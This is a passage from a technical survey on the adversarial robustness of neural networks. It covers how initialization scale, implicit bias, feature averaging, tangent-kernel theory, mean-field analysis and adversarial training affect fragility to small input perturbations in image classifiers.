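Their network has one output, which they divide by a constant α, and the starting weights in layer l have standard deviation β_l. Suppose that the width m is much larger than d, that at least one label exceeds a positive constant, and that training brings the average loss down to order 1/n. If

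α ≫ (m^(3/2) (β₁ + … + β_L))ᴸ,

then in sufficiently wide networks, with high probability, every weight matrix at some point differs from its start by many times its starting size. Size here means the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

For an input of length 1, the output cannot exceed the product of the sizes of all the weight matrices, divided by α. If this bound is tiny at the start, the matrices must grow enormously before the network can match a label of constant size. This growth cannot all happen in one layer, because gradient descent with very small steps keeps the differences between the layers' squared sizes constant.

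With α = 1 and every β = 1/m², the condition holds when m is much larger than L². At width 1,000, these initial weights have a standard deviation of one millionth, compared with 0.045 for hidden weights under He initialization.

The theorem guarantees that the weights move but does not determine where they go. An experiment in *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Weight Decay* (2025) tracks how many directions the weight vectors of 100 ReLU units effectively span. When the initial weights are large, the vectors still span all five available directions well after the network has fitted its data, but when the initial weights are small, the vectors soon concentrate on a few.

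### Why a small gradient early in training is not robustness

Another theorem by Zhu and colleagues concerns two-layer networks early in training. All starting weights have a standard deviation of about 1/mᶜ with c ≥ 1.5, the loss is squared error, and m is much larger than n². Up to a time limit that depends on the width and the training data, with high probability,

perturbation stability / ε ≤ C × (√(n ln m) + n)/m^(c−1) × (1/√(n³m) + 1/m^(c−1/2)),

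where C is a constant. The measure no longer averages over starting weights, so the bound applies to a single network. It falls as the width grows, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that width improves robustness in this regime.

With n fixed, the paper gives the rate as m^(−2.5) for c = 2 and m^(−4.5) for c = 3. These rates keep only the second term in the last bracket, but the first term is larger when m is much larger than n², so the formula gives m^(−1.5) for c = 2 and m^(−2.5) for c = 3.

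A more serious problem is that the output shrinks along with the gradient. The next table shows typical values before training for c = 2, d = 784 and inputs of length 1.

| Width m | Output | Gradient length | Output / gradient length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.036 |
| 1,000 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.036 |
| 10,000 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 2 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.036 |

From the first row to the last, the gradient shrinks by a factor of ten million, but the first-order adversarial distance stays at about 3.6 percent of the input's length. The gradient shrinks because this scheme gives wider networks smaller weights.

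The bound also stops holding before the network fits its labels. Once the outputs reach ±1 on inputs of length 1, a random perturbation of size ε changes them by at least about 0.03 ε on average when d = 784, but the theorem's bound is 0.00002 ε for c = 2, 10 examples, width 1,000 and C = 1. The bound therefore applies only to a network that has hardly begun to learn, and we can't use it to predict how robust the fitted classifier will be.

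Zhu and colleagues trained two-layer networks on MNIST for 50 epochs with starting weights of standard deviation 1/m². The relative weight change grew almost linearly until they cut the learning rate after 25 epochs. Perturbation stability was much lower than under He initialization and fell as width increased.

The relative weight change rose with width and then fell. If all the networks had learned the digits equally well, it should have kept rising, because the starting weights shrink with width while the weights needed for a given output do not. The fall suggests that the widest networks' outputs were still close to zero when training stopped. If so, their low perturbation stability reflects small outputs rather than distant decision boundaries.

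### A large margin in the weights can mean a small one in the inputs

To judge a fitted classifier, we need to know where training ends up. Under the logistic loss or the exponential loss exp(−y f(x)), the weights grow without limit, so only their direction matters. Lyu and Li (2019) and Ji and Telgarsky (2020) found which directions are possible for ReLU networks. Once the loss is low enough that every training example is on the correct side, gradient descent with very small steps turns the weights towards a stationary point of this problem:

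minimize ‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ; θ) ≥ 1 for every training example.

A stationary point satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum, called the KKT conditions, but need not be the minimum itself.

For a linear classifier, ‖θ‖ is the slope, so the solution puts the decision boundary as far as possible from the training examples. For a network, ‖θ‖ measures the size of the weights, not the slope, so keeping ‖θ‖ small can conflict with keeping the boundary far from the examples. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, illustrate this with d training inputs, half labeled +1 and half labeled −1, each with a single nonzero coordinate of size √d.

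They compare two networks with one ReLU unit per example, one with units φ(2xᵢ·x/d − 1) and the other with units φ(xᵢ·x/d), which have no bias. The table adds a network with one unit per class, whose incoming weight vector is the sum of that class's inputs divided by d. All three networks output exactly ±1 on the training inputs. The table's values are for d = 784, after rescaling each unit's incoming and outgoing weights to minimize ‖θ‖² without changing the function.

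| Network | ‖θ‖² | Adversarial distance / input length |
|---|---|---|
| One unit per example, with bias | 1,572 | 50% |
| One unit per example, no bias | 56 | 5.0% |
| One unit per class, no bias | 2.8 | 3.6% |

With the bias, an input has to move half its length before it can switch on another example's unit, so a small perturbation affects only one unit. Without it, each input lies exactly on the threshold of all the other units, so a small step towards all the examples of the opposite class switches on hundreds of units, and their effects add up. Minimizing ‖θ‖² favours the networks without the bias, which are easier to attack.

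Vardi and colleagues prove this for every stationary point when the training inputs have length √d and are nearly perpendicular. A two-layer network with at least n units can fit such data so that no perturbation shorter than about √d/4 flips the classification of a training example. But if each class makes up a fixed share of the examples, the network at every stationary point has adversarial perturbations of order √(d/n), which is about 1/√n of the input's length.

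In their proof, the KKT conditions make each hidden weight vector a weighted sum of training inputs. In units that raise the output, the coefficients are positive for examples labeled +1 and negative for examples labeled −1. In units that lower the output, the signs are reversed. Moving a positive example in the direction −Σ yᵢxᵢ therefore reduces the input to every unit that raises the output and increases the input to every unit that lowers it. Some of the units that lower the output may be off at first, but they are close enough to their thresholds that the first part of the move switches them on. The rest of the move lowers the output until its sign flips.

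The same perturbation, up to its sign, works for every training example and every network that training could converge to. The theorem holds for any width and any starting weights, as long as training reaches a low enough loss.

The theorem also limits the number of examples. At d = 784, it allows up to 261 exactly perpendicular examples, but only about five random ones. Experiments with random inputs and labels used many more, up to d^1.5, with d between 100 and 1,000. At least 92 percent of the examples had margins within 10 percent of the smallest, and a single perturbation much shorter than √d flipped the predictions for all of these. When n = d, the perturbation's size hardly changed between widths of 100 and 8,000. However, these runs continued until the loss fell below 10⁻³⁰, which takes much longer than ordinary training.

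### Clustered data and feature averaging

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extended the argument from training examples to test examples. Their inputs come from k clusters with nearly perpendicular centres of length √d, and all inputs in a cluster share a label. Any stationary point classifies new inputs accurately, but a perturbation of order √(d/k) changes its prediction on almost all of them. Another two-layer network classifies the same data correctly and withstands perturbations of up to √d/8. For tight clusters, copying the label of the nearest training example is also accurate and robust, so the fragility comes from training rather than the data.

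A short calculation shows where √(d/k) comes from. Suppose half of the clusters have each label and the network has one unit per class, whose weights are the sum of that class's centres divided by d. At a cluster centre, the network's output is ±1 and its slope is √(k/d), so the adversarial distance is √(d/k). This is 32 percent of the input's length with 10 clusters and 10 percent with 100. The midpoint between two perpendicular centres is 71 percent of the input's length away, regardless of the number of clusters.

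The condition on the clusters is strict. With exactly perpendicular centres and noise of variance 1 in each coordinate, d must be about 1.4 million before the condition allows even two clusters. If the noise variance is 1/d instead, the condition allows nine clusters at d = 3,072. For nine clusters, √(d/k) is a third of the input's length, but the robust network is only guaranteed to withstand perturbations of an eighth of that length. The contrast between the two networks therefore appears only with many more clusters and much larger d.

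In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) studied gradient descent from a very small random initialization. They proved that, after a finite number of steps, each unit's weights are close to a multiple of the sum of one class's cluster centres. The network then classifies almost all clean inputs correctly, but its accuracy is close to zero under perturbations of order √(d/k). Because the network combines the useful features it learns in a fragile way, small initialization and feature learning do not ensure robustness.

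Li and colleagues also found that more detailed labels can prevent this. If the network is trained to predict clusters instead of classes, each unit learns a single cluster centre. Adding up the cluster probabilities for each class then gives a classifier that withstands perturbations of order √d. Gradient descent finds this robust network even though a fragile one could also fit the detailed labels.

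The proof requires d to be at least of order k¹⁰, or about ten billion for ten clusters, but the same averaging appeared in an experiment with ten clusters and d = 3,072. Li and colleagues also trained 18-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10, labeling the images with either the ten usual classes or two groups of five. On the two-group task, networks trained with ten labels had higher robust accuracy than those trained with two, and the same was true on MNIST. Ten labels also carry more information about each image, so separating the features may not explain the whole gain.

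The activation function also matters. In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, Min and Vidal (2024) replaced ReLU with a polynomial version. On clustered data, the units then tended to learn separate cluster centres, and the classifier was robust. In experiments on real datasets, two-layer networks with the new activation were also much more robust than ReLU networks.

### Weights that training never changes

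Smaller initial weights do remove one source of fragility. As in the earlier linear example, training never changes the part of the first-layer weights that is perpendicular to all the training inputs. If the data lie in a lower-dimensional subspace, that part keeps its initial value no matter how many training examples there are.

Suppose every input (x₁, x₂) in the data has x₂ = 0, with labels +1 at (1, 0) and −1 at (−1, 0). The model is f = a x₁ + b x₂, which two ReLU units can represent. Training brings a to 1 but leaves b at its starting value, because x₂ is always zero. The table gives the distance from (1, 0) to the decision boundary.

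| Starting value of b | Shortest distance in any direction | Distance perpendicular to the data |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.96 | 3.3 |
| 0 | 1 | No boundary |

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove the general version. They fix the output weights at ±1/√m and train only the first layer, whose starting weights have standard deviation β. If ℓ of the d dimensions are perpendicular to the data and a share s of the units is active at an input, the gradient there has a perpendicular part of length about

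β √(sℓ).

With the usual β = 1/√d, this part has length about 0.7 when half of the units are active and ℓ is close to d. The decision boundary should then be close for inputs of length √d and outputs of moderate size. Melamed and colleagues prove that a short perpendicular perturbation flips the sign, but only when ℓ is much larger than the width. For MNIST images, that condition allows at most three hidden units.

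Reducing β to about 1/d shrinks the perpendicular gradient to 1/√d, at which point adversarial perturbations are as long as the input. Weight decay has the same effect, but more slowly. At each step, it multiplies the perpendicular weights by 1 minus the product of the step size and the decay strength. If this product is 10⁻⁵, reducing the weights 40-fold takes about 370,000 steps. Shrinking all the weights equally would not change the network's decisions, but weight decay can, because the loss maintains the weights that fit the data while the others decay.

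Melamed and colleagues projected MNIST images onto a 32-dimensional subspace of the original 784 dimensions and trained three-layer networks on them. Starting with smaller first-layer weights increased the distance to the decision boundary for unrestricted attacks and for attacks perpendicular to the subspace, but barely changed it for attacks within the subspace. Small initial weights can therefore reduce the vulnerability left over from random initialization, but not the vulnerability that training creates by combining features.

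Real images lie only roughly on a subspace. For MNIST, 153 dimensions account for 95 percent of the variance, and for CIFAR-10, 216 dimensions do. Inputs still vary slightly in the remaining directions, so training can also change the weights along those directions, and the network may use those weights to fit the labels.

### How long the starting weights matter

Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, study how fast the effect of the start fades. Their network has two ReLU units and a single input coordinate, and its two training examples lie at −1 and 1. Here maximizing the margin is good for robustness, because it puts the decision boundary at 0, as far as possible from both examples. After t steps of size η, the boundary is still at about

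C / ln(ηt),

where C depends on the starting weights and biases and is almost never zero. If C = 0.5, the boundary is about 0.036 from the best position when ηt reaches a million. Halving this error takes a million times as many steps again. The theorem assumes that the network already classifies both examples correctly, with a loss below 0.5, when the count begins. Smorodinsky and colleagues expect larger networks to be no faster, but they have not proved it.

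Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025), in *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*, claim a direct link between starting scale and robustness, mainly for networks that classify the nodes of a graph. Their bound on how much an attack can change the output has a factor for each layer of

2ᵗ ‖W₀‖ + 2ᵗ⁺¹ ‖W*‖,

where t is the number of training epochs, W₀ is the starting weight matrix and W* is the one to which training converges. They conclude that larger starting weights and longer training both make a network more vulnerable.

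The bound is weak evidence for either claim. After 50 epochs, 2ᵗ is about 10¹⁵, even though the weights are approaching W*. If W₀ and W* are of similar size, starting from zero instead would still leave the larger term in place. The experiments are more informative. Ennadir and colleagues found robustness gaps of up to 50 percent between initialization schemes.

In very wide networks, feature learning also depends on how the variance of the initial weights and the learning rate change with width. The μP scaling rules keep features changing during training even at infinite width. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) explains why the best learning rate approaches a fixed value as networks widen, but its theory does not predict adversarial distance.

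Training can also make the input gradient less accurate at predicting an attack's effect. *How Local Is Local Enough?* (2026) measures how large a random perturbation must be before an image network's response differs from its linear approximation by 10 percent. The values are medians over images, in grey levels on the 0–255 scale.

| Network | Random weights | After training |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
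| ConvNeXt-T | 13.2 | 0.12 |
| ViT-S/16 | 6.9 | 0.16 |

A common attack on CIFAR-10 changes each pixel by up to 8 levels, about fifty times the range over which these trained networks are close to linear. The proofs for random networks rely on the network staying nearly linear over the whole length of the attack, so they do not carry over to these trained networks, even where small perturbations still fool them.

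## Adversarial training in the limit of very wide networks

Adversarial training could in principle remove the fragility that ordinary lazy training leaves, but theorists have reached seemingly opposite conclusions about whether it does. Some proved that wide networks reach a low loss under attack, while others proved that all lazily trained networks stay fragile, or that long adversarial training undoes its own effect. The results differ mainly in their assumptions about the attack, how far the weights move and how the input dimension grows.

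### How the attack enters the training equations

At time t, the attacker replaces each training input xᵢ with a perturbed input x̃ᵢ(t). For squared loss, the output at any input x then changes at the rate

−Σ K(x, x̃ᵢ(t)) [f(x̃ᵢ(t)) − yᵢ].

Ordinary lazy training follows the same equation with xᵢ in place of x̃ᵢ(t). That equation has an explicit solution because the kernel matrix M is constant. In adversarial training, the perturbed inputs depend on the current weights, so the kernel values keep changing even when K itself is fixed, and in general there is no explicit solution.

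In the lazy regime, the training loss still has no bad local minima if the attacker always finds the worst perturbation. The output at a fixed input is linear in the weights, so the loss at any fixed perturbation is a convex function of the weights, and the maximum of convex functions is also convex. This is not guaranteed with PGD. A small change in the weights can make PGD jump from one perturbation to another, so the loss under attack may not even be continuous.

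Gao and colleagues solve this problem with a result from online learning. When an opponent picks a new convex loss at every step, gradient descent keeps its average loss close to that of the best fixed weights in hindsight. In adversarial training, the attack is the opponent. For any fixed weights, the loss under the attack's perturbations is at most the loss under the worst perturbations. Therefore, at some step, the network's loss under the training attack is at most ε above the lowest worst-case loss achievable with weights near initialization.

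### What adversarial training achieves near the initial weights

Gao and colleagues prove this for ReLU networks with H hidden layers. They keep the first and last layers fixed and move any other weight matrix back whenever it is further than R/√m from its initial value. The width m must be at least of order R⁹H¹⁶/ε⁷ and at least of order d². With five hidden layers, ε = 0.1, and R and all constants set to 1, the first bound is about 10¹⁸ units per layer.

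The theorem compares the trained network only with others near the same starting point, all of which could be fragile. To show that a robust one exists, Gao and colleagues study two-layer networks with smooth activations and an initial output of zero. They assume that the tangent kernel can represent a function that stays within ε of the label over all permitted perturbations of each training input. Adversarial training then reduces the loss on attacked training inputs to less than ε at a width of order R⁴/ε², without moving the weights back. The distance R depends on the data, the perturbation size and ε, but not on the width. In the one case they work out, the required width grows exponentially with the input dimension.

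Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020), in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, replaced the exponential width with a polynomial one for two-layer ReLU networks. Their inputs have length 1, and the attacker can move each by at most ρ. Any two training inputs, even with the same label, must be at least δ apart, with

δ(δ − 2ρ) ≥ γ > 0.

So the balls around different training inputs cannot touch. The required width is polynomial in d and (n/ε)^(1/γ).

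The proof starts from a function that fits the labels robustly:

f*(x) = Σ yᵢ q(xᵢ·x).

Here q is a polynomial that approximates a step. It is close to 1 when x is within ρ of xᵢ and close to 0 when x is at least δ − ρ away. As a function of the inner product xᵢ·x, q has to rise from near 0 to near 1 over an interval of length δ(δ − 2ρ)/2. A shorter interval requires a polynomial of higher degree, which is why the width depends so strongly on γ.

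Zhang and colleagues then show that a wide network can approximate f* while its weights stay close to their random initial values. The linear approximation has to hold at every perturbed input, so they check a fine grid of about e^(d ln m) points, ignoring constants in the exponent. The approximation fails at each point with probability about e^(−m^(1/3)), so a width slightly above d³ is enough for this step.

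The required width can be very large even though it is polynomial. With n = 50,000, ε = 0.1, ρ = 0.05 and δ = 1.22 (the typical distance between random inputs in this setting), q can have a degree of about 300 in the proof. The proof bounds the coefficients of q only by a number with more than 500 digits, and the required width grows with that bound. The theorem shows that the width need not be exponential in d, but it gives no usable estimate for a real network.

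Gao and colleagues also prove a result in favour of large networks that holds for any training method. The VC dimension of a family of classifiers is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. A family needs a VC dimension of at least order nd to fit any labels on any n points more than 2δ apart and keep each label throughout a ball of radius δ around its point. Fitting the labels only at the points themselves needs a VC dimension of only about n, and a four-layer network achieves this with one of order n log n. The product nd is also the number of parameters that the law of robustness requires for a slope of constant order.

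### Why convergence and fragility are compatible

The fragility theorem of Wang and colleagues covers every network whose weights are close to their random initialization, including adversarially trained ones. They point out that Gao and colleagues assume a robust classifier exists, and suggest that this assumption may be false. They also note that the convergence results apply to training data, so robustness can still fail on test data.

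The difference between training and test data does not resolve the conflict. The fragility theorem holds for any distribution of inputs chosen independently of the starting weights, and the training set is one such distribution. So if the theorem's conditions held, adversarial training would fail on the training inputs too.

The more important differences are in the initialization and in how far the weights may move. To make the three results comparable, the table rescales the hidden weights to a starting variance of 1, which leaves the network's function unchanged.

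| | Wang and colleagues | Gao and colleagues, two layers | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output before training | About 1 | 0 | About m^(−1/3) |
| Movement allowed per unit | C₀/√m | R/√m on average | R/m^(1/6) |
| Does the constant depend on the data? | No, and it stays fixed as d grows | Yes | Yes |
| Perturbation, relative to the input | About 1/√d | Any size the kernel can fit | Less than δ/2 |
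| Conclusion | The attack succeeds | Low training loss under attack | Low training loss under attack |

The zero start removes the random gradient of length √(d/2) on which the proof by Wang and colleagues relies, though they describe this difference as possibly unimportant. The network of Zhang and colleagues also starts close to zero. At width 1,000,000 and d = 784, its starting gradient has a length of about 0.2 instead of 20, so training has almost no random gradient to cancel.

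At that width, Zhang and colleagues also allow each unit to move further, by 0.1R compared with 0.001C₀ in the fragility theorem. This is still lazy training, because the movement shrinks as the network widens. It also meets the sufficient condition of Chizat and colleagues for lazy training, with κ of order m^(−1/6). Lazy training can therefore occur in regions of very different sizes, and the fragility theorem applies only to the smaller ones. The experiments of Wang and colleagues are consistent with this, since robustness returned once they let the weights move slightly further.

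Low training loss under attack is still weak evidence of good performance on new inputs. The function f* is close to zero at any x that is at least δ − ρ from every training input, and in high dimensions a typical test input is that far away. So f* can be perfectly robust on the training set and no better than guessing on typical test inputs. Adversarial training need not find f*, but the theorem would still hold if it did.

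### A closed formula for adversarial training

In 2020, Rice and colleagues observed that robust accuracy on test images first rises and then falls during adversarial training, which is called robust overfitting. In *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs*, Fu and Wang (2023) try to explain this effect using the training equations of wide networks with smooth activations.

They replace the fixed perturbation limit with a limit on the attacker's effort. For each example, the attacker follows the gradient of the loss for a search time S at a speed ηᵢ(t). In the linearized version, the input gradient keeps its starting value ∇f₀(xᵢ), whose length we can call gᵢ. For squared loss and one output, the error then grows exponentially during the search, and the attack multiplies it by

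aᵢ(t) = exp(gᵢ² ηᵢ(t) S).

They also evaluate the kernel at the clean inputs. With eᵢ for the error at the clean input xᵢ, the output at x changes at the rate −Σ K(x, xᵢ) aᵢ(t) eᵢ. This is ordinary lazy training in which each example has its own learning speed. The solution is

f(x) = f₀(x) + k(x)·M⁻¹(I − e^(−MA(t)))(y − f₀(X)),

where I is the identity matrix and A(t) is a diagonal matrix whose entries are the aᵢ added up over time. In ordinary training, every diagonal entry is simply t.

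As training continues, the entries of A(t) grow without limit and the exponential vanishes. The network then computes the same function as it would after ordinary training. Fu and Wang call this "AT degeneration" and propose it as the main cause of robust overfitting. Stopping early would preserve the differences the attack created between examples.

The formula is exact only if the ratios between the aᵢ stay constant during training, because otherwise the matrices at different times do not commute. Fu and Wang do not state this condition. The conclusion about long training still holds because every aᵢ is at least 1, so e·M⁻¹e falls at a rate of at least 2‖e‖² and all the errors go to zero.

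### Does long adversarial training really undo itself?

Hou and colleagues contrast this result with the convergence theorem of Gao and colleagues, in which adversarial training does find the best robust weights near the initial ones. The two results describe different attacks. In Fu and Wang's equations, the attacker moves an input in proportion to the network's error on it, so the perturbation vanishes once the network fits the label. A PGD attacker can use the full permitted perturbation however small the error is.

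Restoring a fixed perturbation length ρ would not change the outcome, because the slope gᵢ is frozen. The error under attack becomes |eᵢ| + ρgᵢ, which is smallest when the network fits the clean label exactly. If training could also reduce the slope, it might do better by fitting the labels less closely.

Fu and Wang let the input dimension go to infinity while the number of examples stays fixed, and in that limit it is reasonable to freeze the slope. In the earlier linear example, with 784 inputs and 10 training examples, nearly all the slope came from the random initialization, and training could barely change it. Fu and Wang's theorem therefore describes networks whose slope adversarial training cannot reduce, which is consistent with the fragility theorem. Their theorem does not show that a network with many examples per input dimension would gain robustness and then lose it in the same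 way.

Real networks also differ from the prediction. A fully degenerated network would be as fragile as an ordinary one even on its training images, but adversarially trained networks typically keep high robust accuracy on those images. In Fu and Wang's own experiments, a five-layer network ended adversarial training with 21 percent robust accuracy on test images, compared with 5 percent for the kernel fitted to clean images.

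### Choosing a training time for each example

Fu and Wang turn the formula into an algorithm called Adv-NTK. It uses the infinite-width kernel and treats the diagonal entries of A as free parameters, one for each training example and class. The algorithm attacks a separate validation set with PGD and adjusts the parameters to lower the squared loss on the attacked examples.

They tested it on CIFAR-10 with 12,000 training images. Adv-NTK used 10,000 of them to build the predictor and the other 2,000 for validation, tuning 100,000 parameters on those 2,000. The table gives robust accuracy on test images under PGD attacks of up to 8/255 per pixel, averaged over three runs.

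| Architecture | Finite network, adversarial training | Kernel, clean labels fitted exactly | Adv-NTK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 3 layers | 26.9% | 2.8% | 23.5% |
| Fully connected, 5 layers | 21.1% | 4.7% | 21.9% |
| Fully connected, 10 layers | 10.0% | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| Convolutional, 3 layers | 12.6% | 1.3% | 26.8% |
| Convolutional, 5 layers | 11.1% | 1.7% | 23.5% |
| Convolutional, 10 layers | 10.0% | 3.5% | 13.1% |

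Adv-NTK is far more robust than the exactly fitted kernel in every row. Its advantage over the finite networks is less informative, because several of those networks barely exceeded the 10 percent expected from guessing. Fu and Wang also report that Adv-NTK beat only some of the final adversarially trained networks and did not beat the best network found during training. They suggest that finite networks gain extra robustness from being nonlinear in their weights.

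These results support incomplete fitting as a source of robustness, but they do not isolate the effect of adversarial training. The comparison does not include a kernel predictor stopped at the same time for all examples, which might achieve part of the same gain. The algorithm's parameters also need not match any attack that could have occurred during training.

At the larger attack size, depth has opposite effects on the two kernel methods. For fully connected networks, going from 3 to 10 layers raises the robust accuracy of the exactly fitted kernel from 2.8 to 10.0 percent but lowers that of Adv-NTK from 23.5 to 20.2 percent. At the smaller attack size of 4/255, both accuracies increase with depth.

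### When extra width hurts adversarial training

Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, study a random-features model in which training can change the slope. The model has m ReLU units, shifted so that each feature averages zero. The target is a linear function of Gaussian inputs with slope 1, plus noise. The width m, the number of examples n and the input dimension d all go to infinity at fixed ratios. They derive the exact limit of the adversarial risk, the average squared error when an attacker moves each test input by up to ε.

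Since the inputs have length about √d, ε = 1 means a relative perturbation of 1/√d, or 1.8 percent for CIFAR-10. Over such a short distance the model is nearly linear, so the largest error the attacker can cause at a training input is approximately

|yᵢ − f(xᵢ)| + ε × slope.

Hassani and Javanmard show that the slope is nearly the same at almost all training inputs, so adversarial training minimizes the average square of this sum, which penalizes steep functions. They then replace the nonlinear part of the features with independent Gaussian noise and prove that the risk does not change in the limit. A comparison theorem for Gaussian processes reduces the remaining problem to an optimization over five numbers, which a computer solves quickly. Simulations with d = 100 and n = 300 match the formula closely.

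| Setting | Adversarial risk as width grows |
|---|---|
| n/d = 3, almost no attack | Peaks at m = n, then falls to its minimum at infinite width |
| n/d = 3, no noise, ε up to 0.5 | Reaches its minimum at a finite width above n, then rises |
| n/d = 3, ε of 1 or more | Rises to a peak at a width above n, then falls, but stays above the risk of always predicting zero |
| n/d = 100 or 1,000, ε = 0.1, at one of the noise levels | Rises over the whole range shown |

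The third row is surprising, because always predicting zero is itself a random-features model. Predicting zero has a higher loss on the training examples, so adversarial training produces a different model. The attack also leaves little room to improve on predicting zero. Without noise and with ε = 1, the multiple of the true function with the lowest adversarial risk is half the function, and its risk is 0.90, compared with 1 for predicting zero. Overfitting to a finite training set can easily raise the risk by more than that difference.

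The amount of data probably explains the result in the last row. With n = 1,000d, even a network with m = n/100 has ten times as many units as input dimensions, which is ample for a linear target. More units then make it easier to fit noise without improving the fit to the target.

This does not contradict the law of robustness, because a narrow model can stay flatter by not fitting the noise. The analysis is exact, but it covers only a linear target, a fixed first layer, and training without an added penalty or early stopping. A target that needs many features could favour a larger width.

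### Capacity at the start of adversarial training

The results so far barely separate the effect of depth from that of width. *Adversarial Training from Mean Field Perspective* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2025) addresses both with mean-field theory, which treats the signals in a wide random network as Gaussian and tracks their variance from layer to layer. The networks have L trainable layers of m units between fixed random input and output layers. Its results require no assumptions about the data. The adversarial loss is the largest change in the output that a permitted perturbation can cause.

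They measure capacity by the Fisher–Rao norm, which combines the size of the weights with how strongly the network's predictions respond to them. After t steps of adversarial training, the capacity is of order

L − tL²/m.

Depth raises the starting capacity but makes it fall faster, while width slows the fall. The table compares two network shapes, each with about 10 million weights, with all constants set to 1.

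| | 10 layers of 1,000 units | 40 layers of 500 units |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity at t = 0 | 10 | 40 |
| Capacity at t = 5 | 9.5 | 24 |
| Capacity at t = 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Formula reaches zero | t = 100 | t = 12.5 |

The deeper network starts with four times the capacity of the shallower one but has less after ten steps. The formula covers only early training and has certainly stopped applying where it gives zero, so the zeros in the last row do not mean that a network loses all its capacity. Because of the hidden constants, these steps also do not correspond to actual numbers of training steps.

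One way to understand the formula is to suppose that adversarial training reduces the factor by which each layer scales its signal from 1 to 1 − t/m. Over L layers, the product of these factors is about 1 − tL/m, and multiplying by the starting capacity L gives L − tL²/m. Small losses in each layer therefore add up to a large one in a deep network.

A falling norm can be harmless, since shrinking all the weights of a bias-free ReLU network can lower the norm without changing any decisions. Kumano and colleagues consider the fall important because robust fitting needs large capacity. They report that width also strongly affects robustness after full training.

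### Why deep, narrow networks need shortcuts

Kumano and colleagues find that adversarial training shrinks the variance of the weights faster than an ordinary penalty on large weights does. This shrinkage can stop a deep network from learning. If the variance falls 2 percent below its He value, each layer multiplies the mean squared gradient by 0.98 instead of 1. The gradient keeps 82 percent of its mean square after 10 layers, 13 percent after 100, and almost none after 500.

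Kumano and colleagues prove that gradients vanish in this way when a network without shortcuts is deep and narrow, even with careful initialization. In ordinary training, careful initialization is enough to prevent this, and other researchers have used it to train 10,000-layer networks without shortcuts. Greater width helps under adversarial training because the variance then changes more slowly.

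Residual networks avoid the problem. Each layer adds its output to its input, so part of the gradient passes backwards through the addition without being multiplied by any weights. Shrinking the weights weakens only the part that passes through them. Kumano and colleagues prove that residual networks can be trained adversarially even without careful initialization. Like the capacity formula, the proof describes the first stage of training, when the weights are still close to their random initial values.

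## How the tangent kernel changes when a finite network is adversarially trained

In theorems about adversarial training of very wide networks, the tangent kernel stays fixed from the start of training, but in networks of ordinary size it changes. Fort and colleagues found in *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (2020) that during standard, non-adversarial training the kernel changes rapidly for a few epochs (passes through the training data), after which the network behaves much like its linear approximation around the new weights. If adversarial training follows the same course, a fixed kernel might still describe most of it, but that kernel would be the one learned in the early epochs rather than the one at initialization.

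### Measuring a moving kernel

With several classes, the empirical NTK has an entry for every pair of images and every pair of class outputs. For CIFAR-10, with ten classes and 50,000 training images, that is 250 billion numbers, or about a terabyte. Researchers therefore use a few hundred images and average the ten matrices that pair each class's output with itself, which gives one n × n matrix for n images.

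The distance between two such matrices K₁ and K₂ is

1 − tr(K₁ᵀK₂) / (‖K₁‖ ‖K₂‖),

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and ‖K‖² is the sum of all squared entries. This is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the matrices, read as long vectors. It ignores their overall size.

The same cosine measures how well each class's kernel aligns with the labels. We compare the kernel with a matrix that has a 1 for every pair of images from that class and a 0 elsewhere. The kernel's specialization is this alignment divided by the average alignment of all the class kernels with the same matrix. A value of 1 means that the kernel fits its own class no better than the other kernels do on average.

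Several measures describe how evenly the eigenvalues λᵢ are spread. One effective rank is exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is λᵢ divided by the sum of all eigenvalues. *Adversarial LassoNet* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses another, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ². A third measure is the share of Σλᵢ² that comes from the 20 largest eigenvalues. The table applies them to two invented kernels on 500 images. Kernel A has 100 equal eigenvalues and 400 zeros. In kernel B, the top 20 eigenvalues split half of the total equally, and the other 480 split the rest.

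| Measure | Kernel A | Kernel B |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank, with logarithms | 100 | 196 |
| Effective rank, with squares | 100 | 77 |
| Share of the top 20 | 20% | 96% |

Kernel B is more spread out than kernel A by the logarithmic measure but more concentrated by the other two. Two studies using different measures can therefore report opposite trends without contradicting each other.

### Adversarial training reaches a different kernel

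Loo, Hasani and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training*, tracked the tangent kernel of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They trained the network for 100 epochs on either clean images or images that PGD had changed by up to 4/255 per pixel, and computed the kernel on 500 training images.

Under both kinds of training, the kernel came close to its final form within about 30 epochs, but the two final kernels differed. The adversarially trained network's kernel had a higher logarithmic effective rank and lower specialization, which suggests that its features are shared more widely between classes.

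Loo and colleagues also trained a network on clean images for 50 epochs, then on attacked images for 50 more. After the switch, the kernel moved to the adversarial form, but this change was small compared with the one at the start of training. The kernels from standard and adversarial training therefore seem closer to each other than to the random initial kernel.

One way to see what a kernel has learned is to search for images whose weight derivatives point along each of its top four eigenvectors. This search produced noise for the initial kernel, edges that were hard to interpret after standard training, and images that clearly belonged to particular classes after adversarial training.

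### The frozen-kernel experiment

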